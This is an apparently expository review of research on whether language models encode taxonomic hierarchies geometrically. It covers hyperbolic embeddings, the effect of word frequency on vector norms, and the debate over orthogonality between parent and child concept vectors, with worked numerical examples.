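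The angles between the projected vectors Ph are a more direct check, because the layouts predict different values for them. For two siblings at depth 10, perpendicular links predict an angle of 26 degrees at the root, since the siblings share nine of their ten links. A hyperbolic layout with links of length 1 predicts about 0.01 degrees. If a Poincaré probe scores well but the angles are tens of degrees, the model's concepts do not have this hyperbolic layout. An angle as small as 0.01 degrees would also be fragile, because a 0.1% change in one projected vector could be larger than the difference between the siblings.

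The spacetime embedding of WordNet shows that a perfect fit can mean little when the positions can be chosen freely. Anabalón and colleagues gave each noun random spatial coordinates and a time of 0. For each is-a pair, their program checked whether the more specific noun was late enough for a light signal from the more general one to reach it, and if not, moved the specific noun later. The program left the spatial coordinates unchanged at this stage, so *bird* could be as close to *piano* as to *fish*.

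The program then took each noun's parent to be the nearest event in its past, measured by the time a traveller between the two would experience. In batches of 10,000 nouns, this gave about 90% of them the correct line of ancestors. The program then moved the misplaced nouns next to their parents' light cones and repeated the check until no errors were left.

The program used the correct answers to adjust 246,345 numbers, three coordinates for each of 82,115 nouns. The procedure doesn't use the nouns' meanings, so it should work just as well after someone shuffles their names. Anabalón and colleagues suggest that all discrete data may have a perfect representation in three dimensions. If so, we learn nothing specific about WordNet from finding one for it, let alone about a language model. A probe is more informative only because it must compute each position from the model's hidden state,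 and so can fail on concepts it was not trained on.

### Training a model in hyperbolic space

Some researchers use hyperbolic distances to train the language model itself, not just a probe. Their results show what a network can learn but not how an ordinary model stores concepts.

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, retrained small language models on WordNet. One part of their loss pulled each noun towards its parent and away from a noun that was not its ancestor, and another kept parents closer to the centre than their children. They tested whether the models could recognise is-a pairs held out from training, with ten false pairs for each true one. For their largest model, this retraining raised the F1 score from 0.347 to 0.900, while ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier raised it to 0.651.

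The 0.347 comes from comparing sentence vectors by cosine similarity, so it does not measure how much of the taxonomy the original model contained. A trained probe might have found much more. The gap between 0.651 and 0.900 does not isolate the effect of curvature, because the two training methods differ in their losses as well as their geometry.

The retrained models may make little use of curvature. In one of them, WordNet nouns lie between about 8 and 24 units from the centre. But the curvature is −1/384, where 384 is the number of coordinates, so 24 units correspond to 1.22 at curvature −1. A circle of that radius has a circumference only 27% longer than in flat space. Distance from the centre also had a correlation of only 0.346 with WordNet depth, although the loss pushed children outwards. The loss compared each parent only with its own children, so nouns at the same depth in different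 branches did not need to be the same distance from the centre. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) applies the method to SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology.

Menglin Yang and colleagues use hyperbolic space to fine-tune larger models. Their method, HypLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. HypLoRA applies this correction directly in hyperbolic space. If it instead mapped vectors into hyperbolic space, transformed them and mapped them back, the two maps would cancel and leave an ordinary linear correction. The same cancellation makes Chen and colleagues' second matrix redundant. Yang and colleagues report better results on arithmetic and commonsense questions.

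He, Anand and colleagues (2025) went further in *HELM*, training language models of about a billion parameters from scratch with hyperbolic operations throughout. They report gains of up to 4% over comparable Euclidean designs on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Such gains could make hyperbolic models worth building even if ordinary models like Llama and Gemma store their taxonomies in some other way.

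## Vector length as a sign of generality, and the effect of word frequency

If a language model arranges concepts by perpendicular links or in a hyperbolic layout, with general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out, the hypernym in any is-a pair should have the shorter vector. Vector length would then be a convenient sign of a taxonomy, because it is only one number per concept and comparing two lengths would show which concept is the more general.

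Researchers have used several lengths as signs of generality. One is the norm of a word's own vector, such as the embedding of "animal". Another is the norm of a concept vector estimated from many words, such as all the animal names in WordNet. A third is the distance from the centre of the ball in a hyperbolic probe. In a Poincaré probe this distance is 2‖Ph‖, so it depends on the trained matrix P as well as the hidden state h.

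These lengths can rank concepts differently. Suppose the hidden states are (3, 1) for animal and (1, 2) for dog, and P keeps only the second coordinate. The norms are 3.16 and 2.24, which puts dog closer to the origin. The probe's distances are 2 and 4, which puts dog further out.

### What the norm of a word's vector reveals

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, tested whether a word's norm carries taxonomic information. They took pairs of adjacent concepts from WordNet, joined the two words' vectors end to end, and trained a small neural network to predict which word was the hypernym. They then replaced every coordinate with a random number and rescaled each vector to its original norm, so that the network could use only the norm.

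They tested Word2Vec and GloVe vectors, each in two forms, one trained on ordinary text and the other on artificial sentences produced by random walks along WordNet's links. The scores below are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Vectors | Full vector | Random coordinates, true norm | True direction, random norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, ordinary text | 0.916 | 0.504 | 0.906 |
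| GloVe, ordinary text | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.911 |
| Word2Vec, WordNet walks | 0.926 | 0.529 | 0.907 |
| GloVe, WordNet walks | 0.882 | 0.662 | 0.844 |

For vectors trained on ordinary text, the norm alone is almost useless for distinguishing hypernyms from hyponyms, whose median norms differ by only 0.02. The network had to infer each norm from 300 random numbers, so comparing the two norms directly might have detected slightly more.

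The norm does help with the WordNet walks, but hypernyms had longer vectors on average, the opposite of the hypothesis. Klubička and Kelleher suspect that the norm reflects how often words occur and co-occur in the artificial sentences. A long random walk visits each concept in proportion to its number of links. In the small tree, animal has three links and bird has one, so the walk visits animal three times as often.

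### Frequency and variety of contexts

Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained Word2Vec on about 29,000 titles and abstracts from theoretical physics. "October" and "June" appeared in similar contexts, mostly giving the date of a school or conference. "October" occurred 11 times and had a vector of length 3.83, while "June" occurred 73 times and had a length of 5.95. "May" occurred 2,229 times but had a length of only 2.23, because it was usually a verb and its many different contexts pulled the vector in different directions during training.

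Across the whole vocabulary, vector length rose with word frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Length could therefore appear to increase with frequency in a study of rare words and decrease in a study of common words.

The months show only that length and frequency are correlated. In a follow-up study, *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) varied the frequency. They took a word such as "protestant" in Wikipedia and replaced each occurrence at random with one of several invented words, using the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. The invented words had nearly the same contexts but very different frequencies. Their vectors grew longer roughly in proportion to frequency, so frequency affects length directly. When they held frequency constant and scattered more of a word's occurrences at random through the text,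 its vector became shorter.

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, describe the effect of context more precisely. They measure how much a word w changes the probabilities of the words around it:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′ | w) log( p(w′ | w) / p(w′) ).

Here p(w′) is the overall probability of a word w′, p(w′ | w) is its probability near w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This quantity is the information gain of w. Suppose a language has four equally common context words. A word that appears equally often near all four has an information gain of 0. If it appears equally often near only two, the gain is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and if it appears near only one, the gain is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

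For Word2Vec vectors trained on 17 million words of text, information gain accounted for 83% of the variance in squared norm among words with more than 1,000 occurrences. Oyama and colleagues also showed mathematically that the squared norm is approximately twice the information gain, KL(w), after subtracting the frequency-weighted average vector and applying a transformation similar to whitening. The origin then represents the average context in the text, and words such as "the" lie close to it.

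This is a reason to expect shorter vectors for general words. If "bird" appeared only near the first context word and "fish" only near the second, each would have an information gain of 1.39. If "animal" appeared in an equal mixture of their contexts, its gain would be 0.69. The information gain of a mixture is never larger than the weighted average of its parts' gains.

People do not use a general word simply as a substitute for the specific ones. "Mammal" is typical of biology texts, so it may well have a higher information gain than "dog". Rare words can also have high information gain. *Dasyprocta*, a genus of rodents that contains several species, has one of the ten highest values in the corpus. This is partly sampling error, because a rare word appears in only a few contexts, which are unlikely to match the overall word distribution.

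The theory also applies to the final hidden states of language models, but the evidence there is weaker. Information gain accounted for 56% of the variance in squared norm for RoBERTa, 18% for BERT, 11% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-2. Whitening raised the figure for GPT-2 to 43% but barely changed it for Llama 2. In models that predict the next token, information gain instead measures how far the prediction at one position departs from typical word frequencies, which need not reflect how general the current word is.

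### Token embeddings in large models

Menglin Yang and colleagues compared the norms of token embeddings for four groups of words, with frequencies counted mainly in arithmetic problems. The counts vary slightly between models because the models split text differently:

| Words | Mean count | Gemma 7B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to, in, have, that, and, is, for | 4,934–4,994 | 3.160 | 0.951 | 1.027 | 0.353 |
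| how, much, many, time, cost | 2,709–2,713 | 3.561 | 1.222 | 1.429 | 0.456 |
| animal, fruit, number, color, size | 292–300 | 3.765 | 1.325 | 1.494 | 0.499 |
| dog, apple, red and eight others | 97–139 | 3.998 | 1.364 | 1.501 | 0.569 |

In every model, the category nouns have shorter vectors on average than the specific words, as the hypothesis predicts. But the category nouns are also two to three times as common, so an effect of word frequency would produce the same order. The function words have the shortest vectors, although "to" is not a more general concept than "animal". In LLaMA 13B, the average vector lengths of the category nouns and the specific words differ by only 0.007, and their ranges overlap almost completely.

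Yang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of hierarchy but note that the relationship between frequency and norm is correlational. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as "high-frequency abstract tokens" gathering near the origin, which treats frequency and generality as one property.

Frequency may also affect how reliable the norms are. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the embeddings of rare tokens moved more between training checkpoints than those of frequent tokens. The correlation between log frequency and a token's mean distance from its average position was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. The norm of a rare, specific word may therefore depend more on when training stopped than the norm of a common word does.

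### Controlling for frequency

General words are often more common than specific ones. Oyama and colleagues collected 8,158 is-a pairs from four benchmarks, and the hypernym was more frequent in 67% of them. The exceptions are useful for separating the effects of frequency and generality. For example, if a model gives common words shorter vectors and "dog" is more common than "mammal", frequency predicts a shorter vector for "dog", while generality predicts a shorter one for "mammal".

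Differences in word frequency can falsely seem to confirm the hypothesis that general words have shorter vectors. Suppose common words have norm 2 and rare words have norm 3, whatever they mean. If three of four general words are common but only one of four specific words is, the mean norm is 2.25 for the general words and 2.75 for the specific words. Matching words by frequency removes this difference, because common words have norm 2 in both groups and rare words have norm 3 in both.

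When exact matches are scarce, a researcher can use partial correlation. Write r(d, n) for the correlation between depth and norm, and f for log frequency. The partial correlation is

( r(d, n) − r(d, f) × r(n, f) ) / √( (1 − r(d, f)²)(1 − r(n, f)²) ).

If r(d, f) is −0.5 and r(n, f) is −0.8, frequency alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 between depth and norm. The partial correlation controlling for frequency is then 0 if the observed correlation is 0.4, and 0.15/√(0.75 × 0.36) ≈ 0.29 if the observed correlation is 0.55.

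This formula removes only a linear effect of frequency, but Schakel and Wilson's curve rises and then falls. Comparing words within narrow frequency bands is safer. The frequency counts should also come from the model's training text or similar text, since "number" is far more common in arithmetic problems than elsewhere.

Oyama and colleagues applied both a split and a correction to their is-a pairs. They separated the pairs by which word was more frequent, then predicted that the word with the smaller squared norm was the hypernym. For the correction, they subtracted a baseline from each squared norm: the value at the third percentile among words of similar frequency. The accuracies are averages over the four benchmarks:

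| Measure | Hypernym more frequent | Hypernym less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 100% | 0% |
| Squared norm | 94.1% | 24.9% |
| Corrected squared norm | 75.9% | 61.8% |

Without the split, the squared norm would have picked the right word in about 72% of all pairs, compared with 67% for frequency alone. The corrected norm does better than chance in both groups. This is modest evidence that hypernyms have shorter Word2Vec vectors than their frequency predicts, although the gap between 75.9% and 61.8% suggests that the correction doesn't fully remove the effect of frequency.

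However, the corrected norm reflects more than is-a relations. It also separates proper nouns from verbs, with an AUC of 0.84, probably because names appear in more distinctive contexts. A difference in norm between "animal" and "owl" could also come from how distinctive their contexts are, even if the vectors do not encode the taxonomic levels between them.

Klubička and Kelleher found almost no signal in the norms of vectors trained on ordinary text, possibly because they did not correct for frequency. The amount of training may also matter. When Oyama and colleagues trained on Wikipedia for 10 passes instead of 100, squared norm no longer increased linearly with information gain, and words that occurred fewer than 100 times had shorter vectors.

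### Why larger categories get shorter vectors

Concept vectors have a problem unrelated to word frequency. Broader concepts get shorter vectors even when the word vectors are perpendicular and contain no taxonomy, because the average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has squared norm 1/n.

A category of 3 words therefore has a concept vector of length 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and a category of 12 words has one of length 1/√12 ≈ 0.29. The length would be 0.14 for 50 words, the minimum Park and colleagues set for each concept, and 0.03 for 1,000 words.

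Any parent with more words than its child therefore has the shorter vector. The hypothesis would hold for every such pair, even though the vectors contain no information about meaning.

The artefact persists when the words in a category resemble each other. If c is the average cosine between different words in the category, the squared norm of the average is

c + (1 − c)/n.

With c = 0.2, the length is 0.68 for 3 words and 0.52 for 12, although both categories are equally coherent. Two remedies are to draw the same number of words from each category or to average only the dot products between different words. For vectors of length 1, the second gives c, which does not depend on n.

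This correction also works reasonably well when the concepts do form a tree. In the perpendicular-link layout of the small tree, the vector for animal has a squared norm of 1. The average of bird and fish has a squared norm of 1.5, but their dot product is exactly 1. The vector for organism has a squared norm of 0. The average of the four lowest concepts has a squared norm of 0.75, but their average dot product is 1/3, which is closer to 0.

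A researcher can also shuffle the vectors among the words, rebuild all the concept vectors and compare their norms. If broad concepts still have shorter vectors after shuffling, that shortening comes from category size. For length to be a sign of generality, the difference between parents and children would have to be larger with the real vectors than with the shuffled ones.

### Radius that comes from training

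The radius in a hyperbolic probe is hard to interpret because researchers often train the probe so that radius matches depth, as Chen and colleagues did for parse trees. Even on held-out subtrees, the probe might predict depth from word frequency. Rescaling all vectors to the same length does not remove frequency information, since Wilson and Schakel's experiment with invented words found that a vector's direction also changed gradually with frequency. The probe should therefore predict depth better than log frequency alone does. Word co-occurrence could also contribute to the match between radius and depth, since in theory it can produce a component that depends only on depth.

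Some recent work trains models to order items from general to specific by radius. In *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) study models that place images and text in one hyperbolic space. Earlier models of this type reduced the hyperbolic distance between matching items while also trying to keep general items nearer the centre. These aims conflict because, when a general item and a specific item lie in the same direction, the distance between them equals the difference in their radii, so pulling them together removes the order.

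Luo and colleagues instead use only the angle to match images with text, and train the radius separately. In each pair, the more specific item must have a larger radius, by an amount that grows with the angle between the two items. They treat a caption as more general than its image, and a phrase such as "a dog" as more general than a caption about a dog running on grass. The radial order therefore reflects the pairs the researchers supplied, whereas an ordinary language model would have to develop such an order from text alone.

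## Testing whether parent and child directions are orthogonal

Frequency and category size both affect the length of a concept vector, so researchers have also looked at angles. Park and colleagues' requirement on the model's predictions implies that the step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent's vector, and they tested this for several hundred WordNet concepts. Others objected that meaningless categories show the same geometry.

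### What adding a concept vector should change

Suppose a text ends with "At the park we saw a", and a model gives *dog* three times the probability of *eagle* as the next word. Adding the vector for animal to the hidden state should make both words more likely relative to *tree*. Park and colleagues require that it change nothing else, so *dog* should still be three times as likely as *eagle*. A vector that also made *dog* more likely relative to *eagle* would represent a mixture of animal and mammal.

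In their definitions, each attribute w has a set of words Y(w), and an attribute z is subordinate to w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). Bird is subordinate to animal because every word for a bird is also a word for an animal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, like a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to. A vector represents w if adding any positive multiple of it to any hidden state raises the probability of w and leaves all subordinate and causally separable concepts unchanged.

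Dividing the formula for P(y₁ | x) by the one for P(y₀ | x) cancels the sum over the vocabulary, which leaves

log( P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x) ) = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Adding a vector v to the hidden state therefore changes this log ratio by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) for any input text. A researcher can check the requirement using only the unembedding vectors.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

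The requirement restricts the dot products between a concept vector and the words. It does not determine the angle between two concept vectors, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues fix the coordinates by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance over the whole vocabulary. The whitened vectors have mean zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates.

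Suppose the word vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10. Two words at (10, 1) and (10, −1), measured from the mean, have a cosine of 0.98 before whitening. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), where their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10 offsets this change, so the model's predictions stay the same.

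In whitened coordinates, the dot product of two directions equals the covariance of the words' projections onto them, taken across the vocabulary. If a word's language is independent of the sex it refers to, the projections onto the language and sex directions are uncorrelated, so the directions are orthogonal. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, and they estimate one by whitening.

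Their result depends on whitening. When they only centred Gemma's vectors, the cosines between parents and the steps to their children were no longer close to 0. Whitening may not be necessary for unrelated concepts, which *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as almost orthogonal in LLaMA 2 under the ordinary Euclidean inner product.

### From equal projections to right angles

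The contrast between *dog* and *cat* is subordinate to animal, so adding the animal vector must not change that contrast. The dot product of the animal vector with g(dog) − g(cat) is therefore 0, so both words have the same dot product with the animal vector. The same holds for any two animal words, and for any two words that do not name animals. An animal word must have a larger dot product than a non-animal word, because adding the vector raises the probability of animal words.

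This is Park and colleagues' Theorem 4. With a suitable origin, the projection onto the concept's direction is a positive constant b for members and 0 for all other words. They then set the length of the concept vector ℓ(w) to b, which gives

ℓ(w) · g(y) = ‖ℓ(w)‖² if y is in Y(w), and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by ‖ℓ(w)‖² gives each word a score of 1 if it is a member and 0 if it is not. For the concept "animal", "dog" and "cat" therefore both score 1. Park and colleagues expect real models to match this only approximately.

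Their Theorem 8 makes four statements about angles, which in the example are:

- (a) animal is orthogonal to bird − animal.
- (b) animal is orthogonal to bird − mammal.
- (c) animal − plant is orthogonal to bird − mammal.
- (d) animal − organism is orthogonal to bird − animal.

To prove (a), write A and B for the vectors of animal and bird. Theorem 4 gives their dot products with every word:

| Word | B · g(y) | A · g(y) | (B − A) · g(y) |
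|---|---|---|---|
| a bird | ‖B‖² | ‖A‖² | ‖B‖² − ‖A‖² |
| another animal | 0 | ‖A‖² | −‖A‖² |
| not an animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding B − A to a hidden state raises the log ratio between any bird and any other animal by ‖B‖². It does not change the ratio between two birds, or between two animals that are not birds. So B − A represents the contrast between birds and other animals. That contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding A must leave it unchanged. Under the causal inner product, a vector that leaves a contrast unchanged is orthogonal to the vector that represents it, so A is orthogonal to B − A.

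Statement (b) follows from applying (a) to bird and to mammal and subtracting one result from the other. Statement (d) follows from (a) by the Pythagorean theorem, since the squared lengths of the steps from organism to animal and from animal to bird add up to the squared length of the step from organism to bird.

The theorem assumes that exact concept vectors exist and that whitening yields the causal inner product. Its definition of hierarchy requires only that one set of words contain the other, so it covers any nested sets, including ones without an is-a relation.

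### Estimating a concept vector

Theorem 4 implies that a good concept vector gives all the concept's words nearly the same large projection. Park and colleagues look for such a direction with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for separating groups. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the concept's whitened word vectors, the direction is

u = Σ⁻¹μ / ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖,

and the concept vector is (u · μ)u. If a concept's words have mean (1, 1), with variance 0.25 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, then Σ⁻¹μ is (4, 1) and the concept vector is (1.18, 0.29). It relies mostly on the first coordinate, on which the words agree more closely.

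A concept may have only 50 words, far fewer than Gemma 2B's 2,048 coordinates, so the estimated covariance Σ can't be inverted. Park and colleagues use a standard correction that shrinks Σ towards a simpler matrix. They also tried the plain mean μ, but the projections of both training and test words varied more with it.

With this estimator, the words used to fit a concept always have an average score of exactly 1, because the dot product of μ with the concept vector (u · μ)u is (u · μ)², which equals the vector's squared length. Testing whether the direction captures the concept therefore requires words left out of the fitting.

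### Results in Gemma and LLaMA

For each of the 593 noun synsets, Park and colleagues fitted the vector to 70% of the words and scored the other 30%. In Gemma 2B, the held-out words scored close to 1 for most synsets, while random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0. The results were similar for verbs in Gemma and nouns in LLaMA 3 8B.

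They also calculated the effect of adding a vector for the contrast between two parent concepts, such as plant and animal. The numbers are changes in log ratio, with standard deviations across pairs of words:

| Added vector | Change for the same contrast | Contrast one level down | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
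| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the average balance between mammals and reptiles hardly changes. The requirement holds less well for individual words. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often rise or fall by a factor of three or more. These vectors were also fitted to all the words, including those in the table, so some of the success comes from the fitting.

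For statement (a), Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the step from parent to child. They repeated this with a random concept in place of the parent, and with shuffled unembedding vectors. They ran each comparison twice, once with all the words and once with separate 70% samples for parent and child:

| Vectors and parent | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
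| Gemma, true parent | near 0 | near 0 |
| Gemma, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| shuffled Gemma, true parent | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The results were similar for statement (d), for verbs, and for LLaMA 3 8B. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect the semantic hierarchy. They argue that high dimension alone cannot explain the right angles, because a random parent does not give one. They also argue that nested word sets cannot explain them, because the shuffled vectors are no longer at right angles once the samples differ.

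### Invented categories and untrained vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories of about 100 words each, one of which contains *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. The plots showed the same orthogonality as those for animals. They also found it for animal categories after replacing Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

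They also tested six groups of emotion words. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected joy words to have negative projections onto the sadness vector, but the projections clustered around 0. This is weaker evidence against the theory than the results for the nonsense categories, because joy words should also score 0 on sadness under Theorem 4. It does show that we can infer little about how two concepts are related from a right angle between them.

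Part of the explanation is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) compares 3 dimensions, where every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, with 500, where nearly all are close to 0. The standard deviation is 0.58 in 3 dimensions, 0.045 in 500, and 0.022 in Gemma's 2,048.

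Golechha and colleagues point out that if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and Theorem 8 would then hold for any hierarchy, even an arbitrary one. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But if the whitened vectors all have the same length, their mean squared cosine is 1/2,048, the same as for random vectors, regardless of what the model has learned.

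Related words can still have similar vectors when the mean squared cosine is 1/2,048. The average would be the same if the 256,000 tokens formed 2,048 groups of 125, with identical vectors inside each group and orthogonal vectors between groups. Whitening therefore makes most pairs of words nearly orthogonal without forcing related words to be orthogonal. In Gemma, for example, the vectors for mammal and bird are still similar after whitening.

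### Categories as simplices

The objection is strongest against another of Park and colleagues' claims, that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex (a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four, and so on). They argue that a model should be able to raise the probability of fish without changing the balance between mammal and bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, any movement along it would change that balance, but if they form a triangle, the model can move towards fish in the direction perpendicular to the side joining mammal and bird.

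A simplex is weak evidence of meaningful structure, because almost any three points form a triangle, and almost any four points in three or more dimensions form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, the vectors for a handful of categories will form a simplex unless something confines them to a space with too few dimensions. Even Golechha and colleagues' nonsense categories formed one. Equal distances between the corners would not add much evidence, because categories of equal size made from orthogonal word vectors are also equally far apart.

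Some researchers build this geometry into their tools. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) requires the step from a parent to each child to be orthogonal to the parent, and siblings to form a regular simplex. It proves that a hierarchy of depth L with b children per node needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions, which is only 119 for 20 levels and 100 children per node.

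*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a test of a penalty that encourages orthogonality in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features. On a model's unembedding matrix, the penalty gave no obvious advantage, whereas whitening was necessary for meaningful features. The evidence consists of examples of learned features, so it is only a mild reason to doubt that orthogonality matters in practice.

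### Why nesting alone gives a right angle

Suppose a vocabulary has three words with orthogonal vectors of length 1: a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). Let the parent concept contain all three words and the child only a, and let each concept's vector be the mean of its words. The parent is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the child is (1, 0, 0), and the step between them is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of the step with the parent is

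2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

The right angle is exact whatever the three words mean, whether they are *robin*, *trout* and *horse* or *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*. All three words also have a score of 1 on the parent, as Theorem 4 requires.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues give a general version of this calculation for random vectors to explain why their shuffled vectors stay orthogonal when they use all the words. The average result holds in any number of dimensions if a parent's words divide into several children and every concept vector is a plain mean. The steps from the parent to the children, weighted by their numbers of words, then add up to zero, so their average dot product with the parent, with the same weights, is exactly 0 for any vectors.

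Replacing the parent with a random concept does not test for this. Add three more orthogonal words, d, e and f, and use them as the wrong parent. In six dimensions, the child is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the wrong parent is (0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The step from the wrong parent to the child has length √(1 + 1/3), the wrong parent has length √(1/3), and their dot product is −1/3. The cosine is

−(1/3) / ( √(4/3) × √(1/3) ) = −0.5.

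The cosine is negative because the step subtracts the wrong parent's vector. In general, it equals −1/√(1 + N/n) for a child with n words and a wrong parent with N words, none of them shared with the child. The baseline therefore distinguishes nested sets from disjoint ones even when the words have no meaning. It shows that near-orthogonality between random vectors is not enough to produce the result, but it cannot distinguish a real taxonomy from an invented one. Nava and Wyart use the same baseline and find the same right angles in artificial vectors built from a model of word co-occurrence.

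Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, report a similar comparison. They extracted whitened hidden states from 25 image models and 19 language models, averaged the states of each concept's members, and found the relations between parents, children and siblings at every layer:

| Reference concept | Child and reference | Step to child and reference | Steps to two siblings |
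|---|---|---|---|
| true parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| random concept | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

The numbers are cosines. Two unrelated vectors of equal length give exactly −1/√2 ≈ −0.71 in the middle column, so this value contains no information about the taxonomy. If a parent's average includes all its children's members, averaging alone would also produce the 0.00 above it. The 0.73 is more informative, because with a random reference of the same length as the siblings, unrelated siblings would give 0.5, whereas 0.73 implies a cosine of about 0.46 between them. Shang and colleagues therefore have evidence that siblings resemble each other, and this evidence does not depend on orthogonality.

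### What held-out words add

Drawing separate samples for parent and child is a better control, as the simple example shows. For plain means, the dot product of the parent with the step to the child, divided by the parent's squared length, is 1 less than the average score of the child's words on the parent vector. A right angle therefore means that the child's words score as highly on the parent, on average, as the words used to fit it.

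With separate 70% samples, about 30% of the child's sampled words did not help to fit the parent, so they are effectively held out. If the word vectors are orthogonal and meaningless, those words score 0, so the child's average falls to about 0.7. For a parent with N words and a child with n, the expected cosine is approximately

−0.3 / √(N/n − 0.4).

This is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Meaningless word vectors should give about the same cosine as Park and colleagues' −0.2, which they call highly nontrivial in a space of so many dimensions. Gemma's real vectors stay near 0, which is the important result, so the 30% of words not used to fit the parent must score about as highly on it as those that were.

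Scoring held-out words directly shows this more clearly. If we fit the parent to a and b only, its vector is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Words a and b still score 1, but c scores 0. Meaningless categories can therefore pass every test that uses the fitted words but fail when scored on held-out words. In Gemma, held-out words score close to 1, so their vectors must share something with those of other words in the same category, which high dimension, whitening and nested sets do not explain.

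Golechha and colleagues do not report held-out scores for their nonsense categories. Their plots resemble earlier plots by Park and colleagues, which also used all the words. A reader commented on the post that the mammal words in those plots helped define both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so they could hardly have appeared anywhere else. The objection therefore applies to those plots and to the right angles for complete word sets, but mostly not to the held-out scores.

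Leakage between forms of the same noun, such as *dog* and *dogs*, may make the held-out test easier than it looks. Suppose each noun in a nonsense category has four forms with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and different nouns are orthogonal. For each held-out form, the 70% sample contains on average 2.1 other forms of the same noun. The held-out form's score on a plain mean is then about 1.05/2.05 = 0.51, so a meaningless category could get halfway to 1. The shuffled baseline does not reveal this, because shuffling also separates *dog* from *dogs*.

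The comparison words also make the test easy, because random words are rarely related to the concept. Under Theorem 4, mammals must score 0 on bird, just as pianos must. But Gemma's vectors for mammal and bird are similar, so if the vectors are close to the means of their words, mammals probably score well above 0 on bird. Testing words from sibling concepts instead of random words would show how far the model departs from the theorem.

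### An invented taxonomy made of real groups

To check for the first problem, a researcher could build a nonsense taxonomy by assigning nouns at random to nested categories, then rerun the whole procedure with held-out words, keeping all forms of a noun on the same side of the split. Held-out scores near 0 would confirm that WordNet's categories are special, while scores well above 0 would reveal a flaw in the method.

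It would be more revealing to invent only the upper level. Take four real groups, birds, fish, flowers and trees, and put birds and flowers under one invented parent and fish and trees under another. Each group is still coherent, but the parents are wrong. For a rough prediction, suppose that each group's words are scattered around a centre of length 1, that the centres have a cosine of 0.4 if they share a real parent and 0 otherwise, and that there are enough words for the scatter to average out:

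| Parent | Fitted to | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | birds and fish | new bird words | 1 |
| invented | birds and flowers | new bird words | 1 |
| animal | fish only | bird words | 0.4 |
| invented | flowers only | bird words | 0 |

The invented parent passes the ordinary held-out test perfectly, because the data used to fit it included other birds. It would also pass the orthogonality test that uses separate 70% samples. A model that groups birds together and flowers together but has no concept of animal could therefore pass both of Park and colleagues' better controls. Only the tests that leave out an entire child, as in the last two rows, distinguish the real parent from the invented one. The similarity between siblings in Gemma suggests that WordNet's parents would do better than invented ones.

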